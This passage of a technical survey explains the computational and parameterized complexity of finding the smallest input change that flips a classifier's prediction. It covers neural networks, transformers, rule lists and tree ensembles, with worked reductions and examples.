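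The unlimited question is also hard for networks with one hidden layer, given more units. Sälzer and Lange add up |x_i − ½| over all n features, using two ReLU units per feature, and subtract the output of one more unit for each clause. For inputs between 0 and 1, the total can reach n/2 only if every feature is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A classifier that returns 1 when the total is at least n/2 therefore accepts exactly the satisfying assignments. This is MCR with k = n, so the result also applies when change is measured by the number of changed features, provided all n may change.

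Restricting the search to a small neighbourhood of x doesn't remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) builds a network from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. The network takes a number y_v for each vertex v and adds up weight times |y_u − y_v| over all edges. The sum is positive for some input exactly when the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Multiplying every y_v by a tiny positive number shrinks the sum but keeps its sign, so if any input gives a positive output, some inputs arbitrarily close to 0 do too.

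Weng and colleagues' second theorem, unlike their theorem for yes/no inputs, concerns the ℓ1 distance, the total change across features. To prove that the smallest total change is hard to approximate, they have to make partial changes useless. In their real-valued network, a feature counts toward covering a set only once its value exceeds 1 − 1/n. Every useful change is therefore nearly 1, so the ℓ1 distance nearly equals the number of changed features and the logarithmic limit applies again.

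Their method computes a distance within which no flip exists, but it does not guarantee how close that distance is to the minimum. On a small digit classifier with 20 units per layer, it certified an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.031. The exact minimum was 0.078, and an attack that searches for flipping inputs found one at 0.081. Each distance is the most that any single pixel may change, and all the pixels may change at once.

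### Results from 2025 and 2026

The recent results on ReLU networks and transformers are about deciding whether any input produces a certain output. None of them is directly about how many features must change, although some have consequences for MCR.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with few inputs. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions on which it is linear. With n inputs and H hidden layers of at most h units, there are at most on the order of h^(Hn) regions, and one can test them one by one. The paper proves that this method is essentially the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that SAT with three variables per clause takes exponential time. It also proves that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is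 NP-hard. This last result limits how well one can approximate the output value, not the size of the change as in the results above. The dependence on depth also matters when only a few features may change.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single real-valued input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each hidden layer. They encode a whole truth assignment in the digits of that input. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which equals 29/64.

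The encoding leaves the digits 0 and 2 unused, which creates gaps where the network's output can change gradually. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output can't jump. A small subnetwork, applied repeatedly, outputs 0 only near the 2^v valid codes for v variables, and later layers extract the digits and check the clauses. The network has few units per layer but many layers.

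For a classifier that thresholds such an output, MCR is therefore NP-hard with n = k = 1. There is only one feature to change, so all the difficulty lies in choosing its new value. Work on neural additive models had already shown that one feature can be enough to make the problem hard, and the new result shows that it stays hard even when the layers are very narrow. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the output is monotonic in the input. Bournez and colleagues leave open the case of two or three units per layer with arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

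*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking whether *every* input meets a condition is coNP-complete with four units per layer. It extends the hardness to common smooth activation functions with six units per layer, even if the verifier is allowed small numerical errors. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues against assuming that exact verification is hard only for finely tuned weights that never occur in a trained network. Both papers are about outputs over a region of inputs, with no limit on the number of features that differ.

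Transformers, the networks behind large language models, take strings of varying length as input. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified type in which each attention step selects a single position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Unlike NP-hardness, this rules out a polynomial-time method without assuming that P ≠ NP. The problem is this hard partly because the shortest accepted string can be doubly exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

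According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), almost all such questions are undecidable for transformers with both an encoder and a decoder, meaning that no algorithm answers them in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds that results for state space models, an alternative to transformers, are similar to those for transformer encoders. It also studies two restrictions that make the question decidable.

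MCR keeps the string's length fixed and only replaces symbols, so it avoids the extra difficulty and the query stays in NP. It is also NP-hard for the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, by the same reduction from vertex cover. Each position in the string represents a vertex. Attention steps can mark the positions in order from the first, and further steps can check for each edge whether at least one of its two positions holds a 1. The fewest symbols we must replace in a string of zeros to flip the prediction is again the size of the smallest cover.

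## What happens with rule lists, random forests and other ensembles?

MCR is NP-complete for both rule lists and random forests, even though they look easier to understand than neural networks because a person can read every rule and follow every tree. The problem is easy for a single rule or a single tree, but in a list or forest the change has to produce the right outcome across all of them together.

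### Rules that overlap

The simplest rule model is a DNF formula, which is an OR of conditions. The hollyhock classifier has two conditions, "features 1 and 2" and "features 1, 3 and 4". As with the logical circuits earlier, the smallest change from label 0 to label 1 is easy to find because satisfying one condition is enough. Finding the smallest change from 1 to 0 is NP-hard because every condition has to fail.

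Ordyniak and colleagues prove the hardness by a reduction from the hitting set problem. Each element becomes a feature, and each set becomes a condition that requires all its elements to be present. In the starting instance, every feature is present. The label changes to 0 once we switch off at least one feature from each condition, so the smallest change is a smallest hitting set. For the hollyhock conditions at 1111, the smallest change is to switch off only feature 1, which appears in both conditions.

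The same construction encodes vertex cover when every condition tests two features, so MCR is already NP-hard at that length. Finding a change of any size that works takes only polynomial time, because a condition with two tests fails exactly when a two-literal clause holds, and SAT with such clauses can be solved in polynomial time. With three tests per condition, even finding a change of any size is NP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a DNF formula is true under every assignment.

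A decision set consists of conditions and a default label. The model returns the default if no condition applies and the other label otherwise, so the smallest change that flips a prediction is always easy to find when the prediction is the default. Suppose a bank refuses loans by default and its conditions describe the applicants who get one. A refused applicant then only has to meet one condition. If the bank instead grants loans by default and its conditions are grounds for refusal, a refused applicant has to avoid all of them, and finding the smallest change that does this is NP-hard.

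To change the label that a rule list (or decision list) returns, we have to satisfy a rule with the new label and make every earlier rule with the old label fail. The hollyhock list returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are present, then 0 if feature 1 is absent, then 1 if features 3 and 4 are present, and otherwise 0. At 0000, the second rule applies. We need two flips to satisfy the first rule but three to reach and satisfy the third, because we have to switch on feature 1 to make the second rule fail, as well as features 3 and 4.

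Rule lists are hard in both directions because they can express any CNF formula and any DNF formula. Audemard and colleagues use a known conversion for CNF. The list has one rule for each clause, which returns 0 when the clause fails, and a final rule that returns 1. For example, the clause "feature 1 or feature 2" becomes "if features 1 and 2 are both absent, return 0".

We can also write a decision tree as a set of rules, one for each path to a leaf, and MCR is easy for these rules. Satisfying the tests on one path makes all the other paths fail, whereas in a general decision set other rules may still apply. A DNF formula whose terms exclude one another is a d-DNNF circuit, so the counting method for such circuits finds the minimum change in both directions. Ordyniak and colleagues call the gap between trees and rules counter-intuitive because rules seem simpler than trees, but overlap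 between the rules explains it.

### Turning clauses into trees

Audemard and colleagues translate a CNF formula with c clauses into a random forest of 2c − 1 trees. Each of the first c trees represents one clause. It tests the clause's variables one after another, returns 1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true, and returns 0 if none does. The other c − 1 trees always return 0. A majority requires at least c votes, so the forest returns 1 only if every clause is true. The translation takes linear time, so the hardness of MCR for CNF classifiers carries over to forests.

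The vertex cover formula for the triangle has three clauses, "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3", so its forest has five trees. The instance 000 gets no votes for label 1, 100 gets two and 110 gets three, which is a majority. The minimum change from 000 is therefore two flips. Each clause tree alone needs only one flip to return 1, and the bottom-up calculation finds that flip immediately. But vertex cover is hard because we have to choose flips that make several trees return 1 at once, and we can't identify those by solving each tree separately.

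If the constant trees return 1 instead of 0, the forest outputs 1 whenever at least one of the other c trees does, so it computes the OR of those trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* uses this version to turn DNF formulas into ensembles.

Audemard and colleagues cover boosted trees by giving every tree in the forest the same weight, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Constant trees only move the threshold of the vote. If weights can be negative, one constant tree is enough. We give each of the c clause trees the weight 1 and a tree that always returns 1 the weight −(c − ½). The total is then at least 0 only if all the clause trees return 1. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* also extends its results to soft voting, where each model contributes a probability instead of a yes or no.

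### Many small models

An ensemble can grow by adding models or by making each model larger. The table gives the cost of MCR when one of the two stays below a fixed limit, according to Ordyniak and colleagues and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*

| | Decision trees | Decision lists | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single model of any size | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
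| Any number of models, each of fixed size | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A fixed number of models of any size | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete from two models on | NP-complete |

Keeping the models small does not make the smallest change easier to find for any of the four types. Each clause tree in the triangle forest has only two tests and three leaves, and the reduction from vertex cover produces trees of this size for every graph. The clause "feature u or feature v" can also be written as a linear model, since it holds when y_u + y_v ≥ 1, or as a small network or a short decision list.

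Finding the minimum change for a forest becomes hard once its trees can have two tests. With only one test per tree, each vote depends on a single feature, so the ensemble is an additive model and the greedy method finds the minimum change however many trees there are.

In the vertex cover forests, switching on every feature always flips the label, so only the *smallest* change is hard to find. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that with two tests per tree, it can be NP-hard to find any change at all. They reduce from clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains q vertices that are all joined to each other. In simplified form, their forest has one feature for each of the graph's n vertices and three kinds of tree:

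- For every pair of vertices without an edge, n identical trees return 0 if both vertices are present and 1 otherwise.
- For every vertex, one tree returns 1 if the vertex is present.
- Constant trees return 0, and there are just enough of them that a majority needs q more votes than the pair trees can supply.

If two of the chosen vertices have no edge between them, the forest loses n votes. The vertex trees can supply at most n, so the total stays below the threshold. The forest therefore returns 1 exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique of at least q vertices. The problem remains hard even if all the trees test their features in the same order.

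### A fixed number of trees

Limiting the number of trees, T, makes the query easier. Every instance ends at one leaf in each tree, and those T leaves determine the vote. We can therefore try every way of choosing one leaf per tree. A choice is compatible if it does not require two different values for the same feature. For each compatible choice that gives the other label, we count the features whose required value differs from their value in x. The smallest count is the minimum change.

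Audemard and colleagues write the hollyhock classifier as three boosted trees, which return 1 if the weights of the trees that return 1 add up to more than 0.5:

- The first tree has weight 0.5 and returns 1 if feature 1 is present together with feature 2 or feature 3.
- The second has weight 0.25 and returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are present, or if features 3 and 4 are present and feature 2 is absent.
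- The third has weight 0.25 and returns 1 if features 1, 3 and 4 are present.

The trees have four, five and four leaves, so there are 80 ways to choose one leaf from each. Many choices can be ruled out immediately, such as those that require feature 2 to be present in the first tree and absent in the second. Label 1 requires the first tree and at least one of the others to return 1. One compatible choice requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent, which takes two flips from 0000 and gives a total weight of 0.75. Another requires features 1, 3 and 4 without feature 2, which takes three flips. The minimum is two flips, as before.

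Ordyniak and colleagues describe the same idea as merging the trees. They attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then label each final leaf by the vote along its path. This produces an ordinary decision tree, so the method for a single tree applies. They leave open whether all their algorithms for ensembles also work with more than two labels, but this one does, because each final leaf fixes the votes of all T trees. The algorithm also works with numeric features and thresholds. A choice of leaves then gives several intervals for a feature, and the choice is compatible if the intervals for each feature overlap.

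An ensemble of T trees with at most L leaves each has at most L^T ways to choose one leaf per tree. Three trees with 50 leaves each give 125,000 choices, which a computer can check quickly, but ten such trees give almost 10^17. Checking every choice takes polynomial time for any fixed T, but each extra tree multiplies the work by up to L.

A better result would be a method that is fixed-parameter tractable in T, meaning that its running time is some function f(T) multiplied by a fixed power of the input's size. The function could grow very fast, but for a given number of trees, larger trees would add only a moderate amount of work. In 2024, Ordyniak and colleagues proved that MCR is W[1]-hard in the number of trees, which is strong evidence that no such method exists. W[1] plays a role similar to NP's for questions of this kind. Clique, with the clique size q as the parameter, is one of the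 hardest problems in W[1], and most theorists believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable.

The proof uses the problem of finding a clique in a graph whose vertices are divided into q groups, with one vertex from each group. Each vertex is a feature. For every pair of groups, one tree returns 1 if exactly one vertex from each group is present and an edge joins the two. The forest contains these q(q − 1)/2 pair trees and one fewer tree that always returns 0, so it returns 1 only if all the pair trees do. The present vertices then form the required clique. For q = 4, the forest has 6 pair trees and 5 constant trees, regardless of the size of the graph. Only the size of the pair trees grows with the graph, since each has one leaf labeled 1 for every edge between its two groups. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for forests, with the number of trees T as the parameter, would therefore give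 one for clique.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* adds an upper bound by placing MCR for tree ensembles in the class W[P]. This class contains the problems that can be translated, without making the parameter depend on the input's size, into deciding whether a given logical circuit can output 1 when exactly p of its inputs are 1. For a forest, we can use one input per leaf and set p = T. The circuit checks that the inputs set to 1 select one leaf in each tree, that these leaves are compatible, that their votes give the other label, and that the number of changes is at most k.

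The class W[P] is probably much larger than W[1], so there is a gap between the two bounds. There is no gap if the number of changes is unlimited. We can draw a graph with one vertex per leaf and an edge between any two compatible leaves from different trees. Since every conflict involves only two leaves, a clique with one leaf from each tree always corresponds to a real instance. The paper uses a reduction to clique to show that checking a sufficient reason is exactly as hard as the complement of a W[1] problem. The number of changes is harder to represent in this graph, because several leaves may require the same flip, which counts only once.

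### When leaves or rules are few

If the number of leaves per tree has a fixed limit, L^T depends only on the number of trees T, and MCR becomes fixed-parameter tractable in T. But even with three leaves per tree, 3^T grows exponentially, in line with the NP-hardness for forests of small trees. The limit also restricts the size of each tree, since a binary tree with L leaves has only L − 1 tests. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* therefore goes too far when it suggests that limiting the leaves allows efficient computation even for arbitrarily large ensembles.

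Ordyniak and colleagues have a more useful result for trees in which one label is rare. They prove that MCR is fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by the number of trees and the number of leaves with the rarer label in each tree. The same holds for decision lists and decision sets when the parameter is the number of models and the number of rules in each. They derive both results from a general theorem about logical circuits with majority gates, but a simple table also works.

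Suppose the ensemble contains R conditions in total. The table has one entry for each set of conditions, which records the fewest flips that make exactly those conditions fail. We process one feature at a time. Keeping a feature's value makes some conditions fail and flipping it makes others fail, so each entry leads to at most two new ones. After the last feature, the set of failed conditions determines which rule applies in each list, and therefore how the ensemble votes. The minimum change is the smallest entry among the sets that produce the other label.

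The table has 2^R entries, however many features there are. With 15 conditions and a thousand features, we compute about 33 million entries.

For a tree, the conditions are the paths to leaves with the rarer label, because the tree returns that label exactly when the instance satisfies one of those paths. If three trees each have 5 leaves labeled "grant" and 1,000 labeled "refuse", they have 15 conditions in total, although there are more than a billion ways to choose one leaf per tree.

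### Linear models and networks that vote together

Merging does not work for linear models, because a linear model over many features may need exponentially many leaves when written as a tree. MCR is already NP-hard for two linear models that vote together. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves this by a reduction from subset sum, which was also used to prove hardness for networks with two hidden units.

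With the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and the target 13, each number becomes a feature, and s is the sum of the numbers whose features are present. The first model returns 1 if s ≤ 12.5, and the second returns 1 if s ≥ 13.5. A tie counts as 1, so the ensemble returns 0 only if both models do, which happens only when s is 13. The label at 000 is 1, and the only way to flip it is to switch on the features for 4 and 9. In general, a flip exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. A third model that always returns 1 could replace the tie rule.

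To prove MCR hard, the paper reduces from a variant of subset sum that asks for *exactly* k numbers. This reduction can fail when fewer than k numbers reach the target, because MCR with budget k then returns Yes although the answer to the original problem may be No. Reducing from ordinary subset sum and setting MCR's budget to n avoids the error, so the hardness result stands.

As with unequal costs in a single linear model, the reduction requires large numbers. If two scorecards each award whole-number points with totals between 0 and 100, we can keep a table of the fewest flips that lead to each pair of totals. The table has 101² = 10,201 entries, and we update it once per feature. For T scorecards it has 101^T entries, which is manageable only when T is small. Small weights don't make the problem manageable for many scorecards, since the vertex cover ensembles use only the weights 0 and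 1.

Combining neural networks does not change the complexity class, unlike combining trees or linear models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that a single network can replace an ensemble of networks. The construction places the networks side by side, extends the shallower ones with layers that pass values through unchanged, and combines the outputs in a new final layer. The resulting network is only polynomially larger than the ensemble, so a polynomial-time method for single networks would also work for ensembles.

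The paper's final layer adds up the networks' raw outputs. This is not a majority vote, because one network with a very large output could override all the others. With yes/no features, two extra ReLU units per network fix this. We first multiply the weights and constants by positive numbers that make them all whole, which doesn't change any label. Each network's raw output z is then also a whole number, and max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) turns it into a vote of 1 or 0, which the final unit can count. The same difference was used to read binary digits in neural additive models.

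Both problems are NP-complete, but they can take different amounts of time in practice. An ensemble of ten equally sized networks has ten times as many hidden units as a single network, and the worst-case search through the integer program grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

### Few deep trees or many shallow ones?

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* draws a practical recommendation from these results: where interpretability is a priority, a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. The count of leaf choices supports this if the total number of leaves stays the same. Suppose we can distribute 200 leaves among the trees:

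| Trees | Leaves per tree | Ways to choose one leaf per tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 6.25 million |
| 20 | 10 | 10^20 |

Deeper trees usually have more leaves. A full tree of depth 20 has about a million, so three of them give more than 10^18 ways to choose one leaf from each. The amount of computation depends on the number of leaves, so a deep tree adds little only if most of its branches end early.

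The recommendation also fails for trees with one test each, because an ensemble of them is an additive model and MCR is easy for any number of trees. The total number of features matters too. A hundred trees with ten leaves each allow 10^100 choices of leaves, but if the trees test only 20 yes/no features in total, there are about a million instances to try. L^T is also only the worst case for enumerating leaf choices. A SAT or MaxSAT solver can rule out many incompatible choices at once, so it may answer the query for a forest far too large for enumeration.

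The paper's advice against including even a few linear models in an ensemble also needs qualifying, because two models with small whole-number weights cause no difficulty.

The complexity results do not address accuracy. People train ensembles because combining many models tends to improve predictions and make them less sensitive to the particular training data. Replacing a hundred shallow trees with three deep ones gives up some of that benefit, but the paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how much.

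## Does it help if only a few changes are allowed?

Small changes matter most in practice, because a refused applicant has little use for a list of forty. The hardness results above let the budget k grow with the number of features, n. If k stays small, a brute-force search can list every set of at most k features, flip all the features in each set, and run the model on the result. Each set needs only one run, because a smallest change flips every feature in its set. There are about n^k sets, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k. Ordyniak and colleagues note that this method works for every model that runs in polynomial time.

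However, k is in the exponent, so the search time grows quickly as k increases. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and there are 80,007,984 ways to choose three of them. A computer that runs the model a million times per second would check them all in 80 seconds. There are about 6 × 10^27 ways to choose 13 pixels, which would take the same computer about 200 trillion years.

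Brute force also works only if each feature has few possible values, because it has to try every combination of new values for each set of features. With real-valued features the method fails, since MCR for neural networks is NP-hard even with only one feature to change.

A small budget doesn't help in the same way with smallest sufficient reasons. For MCR, a budget of 0 is trivial and a budget of 1 takes n + 1 runs of the model. But a sufficient reason of size 0 exists exactly when the model gives every instance the same label, and Ordyniak and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-hard even for decision sets whose conditions test three features.

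### Getting k out of the exponent

Some problems, such as vertex cover, can be solved much faster than by brute force. The algorithm picks any edge that the chosen vertices do not yet cover. Every cover contains at least one of the edge's two ends, so the algorithm tries adding each end in turn and repeats with the edges that remain. It stops after k picks because the cover can have at most k vertices. The search therefore has at most 2^k branches, and each branch takes time proportional to the size of the graph. For a cover of ten vertices in a graph with a thousand, that is at most 1,024 branches, whereas brute force would try about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Vertex cover is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k.

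Nobody knows a comparable method for clique. In vertex cover, an uncovered edge narrows the next choice to two vertices, but a clique could start at any vertex and continue with any of that vertex's neighbours. Both problems are NP-complete, so the difference appears only when k is treated separately from the rest of the input.

XP is the class of problems that can be solved in time n^f(k) for some function f. MCR with yes/no features is in XP for every polynomial-time model, because brute force solves it within such a bound. The classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on lie between the fixed-parameter tractable problems and XP, and each contains the one before. Their definition uses the question of whether a logical circuit can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are 1. W[t] contains the problems that translate into this question for circuits of some fixed depth, with at most t gates that have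 more than two inputs on any path from an input to the output. The translation may change k, but the new value must depend only on the old one.

A circuit that checks for a clique needs one large gate on each path from input to output. For each pair of vertices without an edge, a small gate checks that the two are not both chosen, and one large AND combines the results. Hitting set needs two large gates on each path, because each set requires a large OR to check that it contains a chosen element, and a large AND combines the results. Clique is complete for W[1] and hitting set for W[2]. Szeider (2011) points out in *The Parameterized Complexity of k-Flip Local Search for SAT and MAX SAT* that a fixed-parameter algorithm for a problem that is hard for any of these classes would refute the exponential time hypothesis.

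### Short clauses and short conditions

Szeider studied MCR for CNF formulas under another name, nine years before Barceló and colleagues' paper. Programs that solve SAT by local search start from an assignment and flip a few variables at a time. Szeider asks whether flipping at most k variables of a given assignment can satisfy every clause. This is the same question as MCR when the formula is the classifier and the assignment is an instance with label 0.

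When every clause has at most d literals, the idea behind the vertex cover search still works. Szeider credits this algorithm to Dantsin and colleagues:

1. If the current instance satisfies every clause, stop with the answer Yes.
2. If k flips have already been made on this branch, give the branch up.
3. Otherwise take any violated clause, and start one new branch for each of its variables by flipping that variable.

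This search finds a solution whenever there is one. Suppose y is an instance with label 1 within k flips of x. Since y satisfies the violated clause and the current instance does not, they differ on at least one of the clause's variables. Flipping that variable brings the search one step closer to y. So some branch reaches y within k steps, unless it finds another solution first. The search has at most d^k branches.

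In CNF, the hollyhock classifier has the clauses "feature 1", "feature 2 or 3" and "feature 2 or 4". Suppose the search starts at 0000 with k = 2 and takes the first clause. That clause has only one variable, so the search must flip feature 1. The resulting instance, 1000, violates "feature 2 or 3", and flipping feature 2 gives 1100, which satisfies every clause. With k = 1, the search would have stopped at 1000 and answered No, because there was no other branch to try.

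The gain over brute force is large even for modest budgets. The table assumes 784 features and clauses with three literals.

| Budget k | Sets of exactly k features | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 27 |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10^12 | 243 |
| 13 | about 6 × 10^27 | 1,594,323 |

Ordyniak and colleagues adapt the search to decision lists. For each rule with the other label, they first flip the features that must change for the rule to apply. If an earlier rule still applies to the resulting instance, one of its conditions has to fail, so they branch on its features, except those already flipped or mentioned in the target rule. With at most d tests per rule, the search takes time d^k times the square of the list's size. In the hollyhock list at 0000, the rule "features 3 and 4 give 1" needs a third flip, of feature 1, which the branching step adds. The method also covers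 decision sets, because one can rewrite any decision set as a list without lengthening its conditions.

For T lists that vote together, the method tries every combination of which rule applies in each list. With r rules per list, this multiplies the work by r^T, so the method is better suited to two or three lists than to a hundred.

### Long conditions and majority votes

If a condition may test any number of features, d can be as large as n, and the bound d^k is no better than brute force. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that MCR is then W[2]-hard in k for both decision sets and decision lists, where their 2024 paper had proved only W[1]-hardness. Their proof is the reduction from hitting set described earlier, which leaves k unchanged. Szeider also uses hitting set to prove W[2]-hardness for CNF formulas. He shows that the problem stays W[1]-hard even when every variable occurs in at most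 three clauses, so limiting how often variables occur cannot replace limiting clause length.

With random forests, even tiny trees don't help. In the vertex cover forest described earlier, the constant trees force every edge to be covered, so the search with 2^k branches applies. Without the constant trees, the forest returns 1 as soon as more than half of the edges are covered, and MCR from the all-zero instance becomes majority vertex cover, the problem of covering more than half the edges with k vertices. Fellows, Flum and colleagues (2008) prove in *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates* that this problem is W[1]-complete. The branching step no longer works because an uncovered edge may stay uncovered.

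For the triangle, removing the constant trees lowers the minimum change from two flips to one, because a single vertex covers two of the three edges. So finding the smallest change can become harder even when the change itself gets smaller.

Ordyniak and colleagues use their clique forest, with the clique size as the budget, to reach the same conclusion for forests of small trees. MCR remains W[1]-hard even when the parameter is k + T, the budget plus the number of trees, provided that the trees can be large.

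Suppose a forest has one tree for each clause of a CNF formula with two literals per clause, and enough constant trees to leave x exactly one vote short of label 1. The query is then whether at most k flips can satisfy more clauses than x does. Szeider proved this problem W[1]-hard, and *Parameterized Local Search for Max c-Cut* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that no algorithm solves it in time f(k) times the formula's size to the power o(k), unless the exponential time hypothesis fails. Since o(k) means anything that grows more slowly than k, an exponent of √k is impossible under that hypothesis, though k/2 might still be possible. For forests of three-leaf trees, then, worst-case search time must grow with k in much the same way as brute force's.

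Szeider shows that the search does become easier when clauses are short and each variable also occurs in only a few of them. Two features are linked if they appear in the same clause. If a set of flips splits into parts with no links between them, no clause is affected by more than one part, so the parts' gains and losses add up. If flipping the whole set increases the number of satisfied clauses, flipping at least one part alone does too, so only connected sets of features need to be tried. Each feature has a bounded number of links, so the number of connected sets of size k is at most n times a factor that doesn't depend on n. The same reasoning applies to a forest that is one vote short of flipping, if each tree tests few features and each feature appears in few trees.

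### When the wiring is simple

Another way to make the problem easier is to leave k unrestricted and limit the complexity of the model's structure. Ordyniak and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for logical circuits with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. If the number of majority gates has a fixed limit, a smallest change can be found in fixed-parameter time, with the circuit's rank-width as the parameter.

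Rank-width measures, roughly, how complicated the connections are between the two halves of a circuit as one repeatedly cuts it in two. A simple bound is enough for most uses. If deleting r gates leaves no loops in the wiring (ignoring the direction of the wires), the rank-width is at most 3 · 2^r. The hollyhock formula y1 ∧ (y2 ∨ (y3 ∧ y4)) has no loops, so r = 0 and its rank-width is at most 3.

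The theorem covers MCR because a short logical formula can express the query. The formula is about sets of gates. For a set S of features, it says that:

- A is the set of gates that output 1 when the circuit runs on x;
- A′ is the set of gates that output 1 when the circuit runs on x with the features in S flipped;
- the output gate belongs to exactly one of A and A′.

The formula expresses that A is correct through a local rule for each type of gate. For example, an AND gate belongs to A exactly when all its inputs do, and one such statement covers all the AND gates. Majority gates require counting, and each needs its own statement, so their number must be limited. An algorithm by Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke then finds the smallest S that satisfies the formula. A formula for sufficient reasons must also quantify over every way of completing the instance, which MCR does not require.

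To obtain their results for ensembles with few rules or few leaves of the rarer label, Ordyniak and colleagues translate those models into such circuits. Each tree becomes one AND gate for each path to the rarer label, followed by an OR gate. One majority gate at the end counts the votes. Deleting the AND gates removes all the loops.

The theorem is far less practical for computation than the simple table of failed conditions. For the earlier ensemble with 15 conditions, the bound on the rank-width is 3 · 2^15 = 98,304, and the running time grows at least exponentially with the rank-width. The theorem is useful mainly for quickly showing that a new type of model has some fixed-parameter algorithm, after which one can look for a better one.

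When decision diagrams vote together, the order in which they test features can affect the difficulty of MCR more than their size does. Ordyniak and colleagues (2024) consider ordered diagrams and measure their width, roughly the number of nodes at one level. If all the diagrams test the features in the same order, we can run them side by side and record one node from each. This gives a single diagram with at most w^T nodes per level for T diagrams of width w. Three diagrams of width 10 give up to a thousand nodes per level, which the bottom-up calculation handles easily. If the diagrams use different orders, they have no common level at which we can combine them. MCR is then NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in k, even for a fixed number of diagrams of fixed width.

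### Shallow and deep networks

The problem is already NP-complete for neural networks with one hidden layer, so NP-completeness doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore looked for a difference using parameterized complexity, with k as the parameter. They count the output unit as a layer, so a six-layer network has five hidden layers.

Their result uses the classes W(Maj)[t], which are defined like W[t] except that the circuits contain only majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. These gates suit neural networks because both add up their inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. Fellows, Hermelin and colleagues (2008), in *A purely democratic characterization of W[1]*, show that W(Maj)[1] equals W[1] and that W(Maj)[t] contains W[t] at every level. They could only offer a conjecture about whether W(Maj)[t]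 is strictly larger than W[t] from the second level on.

Barceló and colleagues prove that for every t ≥ 1, MCR for networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The problem is therefore in W(Maj)[10] for six layers (t = 1) and W(Maj)[11]-hard for 36 layers (t = 11). If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], MCR is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. More generally, if W(Maj)[3t + 8] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[3t + 7], MCR is harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for those with 3t + 3.

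The hardness half of the proof turns majority circuits into networks. The difference of two ReLU units, used earlier to read binary digits, can also detect a majority among a gate's inputs, so the network has as many layers as the circuit has levels. The definition of W(Maj)[t] allows at most t large gates on a path, but small gates can make the circuit as deep as any constant. Barceló and colleagues therefore compress the small gates. A path passes through at most t + 1 clumps of them, and each clump depends on a bounded number of inputs, so two levels can replace it. With the t large gates and one additional gate at the output, this gives t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3 levels.

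The other half turns networks into majority circuits. After scaling, every value in the network is a whole number no larger than some bound S. Then max(0, z) is just the number of thresholds 1, 2, …, S that z reaches, so S units with outputs 0 or 1 can replace one ReLU unit. This keeps the circuit small enough only if S is not too large. Barceló and colleagues therefore restrict each weight and constant to a number of digits proportional to log N, where N is the number of units, including the inputs, so a weight can be about N^5 but not about 2^N. Even so, S grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the argument requires the depth to be fixed. Expressing the flips and converting weighted sums into majority votes takes up to four more levels, which is why 3t + 3 becomes 3t + 7.

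The separation also assumes that every W(Maj) class is strictly larger than the one before. Most theorists expect hierarchies like this to be strict, but the assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

The theorem doesn't separate networks of similar depth. For 33 layers, it gives hardness only for W(Maj)[10], which already contains the problem for six layers, so it doesn't separate six layers from 33. It separates 12-layer networks only from those with at least 54 layers. These gaps arise because the theorem's lower and upper bounds are far apart, and the lower bound is especially loose. It gives only W[1]-hardness at six layers, but MCR is already W[2]-hard at two layers, because a single hidden layer with one unit per set can encode hitting set.

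The query is therefore not easy for shallow networks in this analysis, and brute force is still possible for deep ones. If the features are yes/no, the query is in XP for both. Checking whether changing three of 784 pixels can flip a prediction takes about 80 million runs of the network, whether it has six layers or 36.

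## What does it cost for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and does the distance matter?

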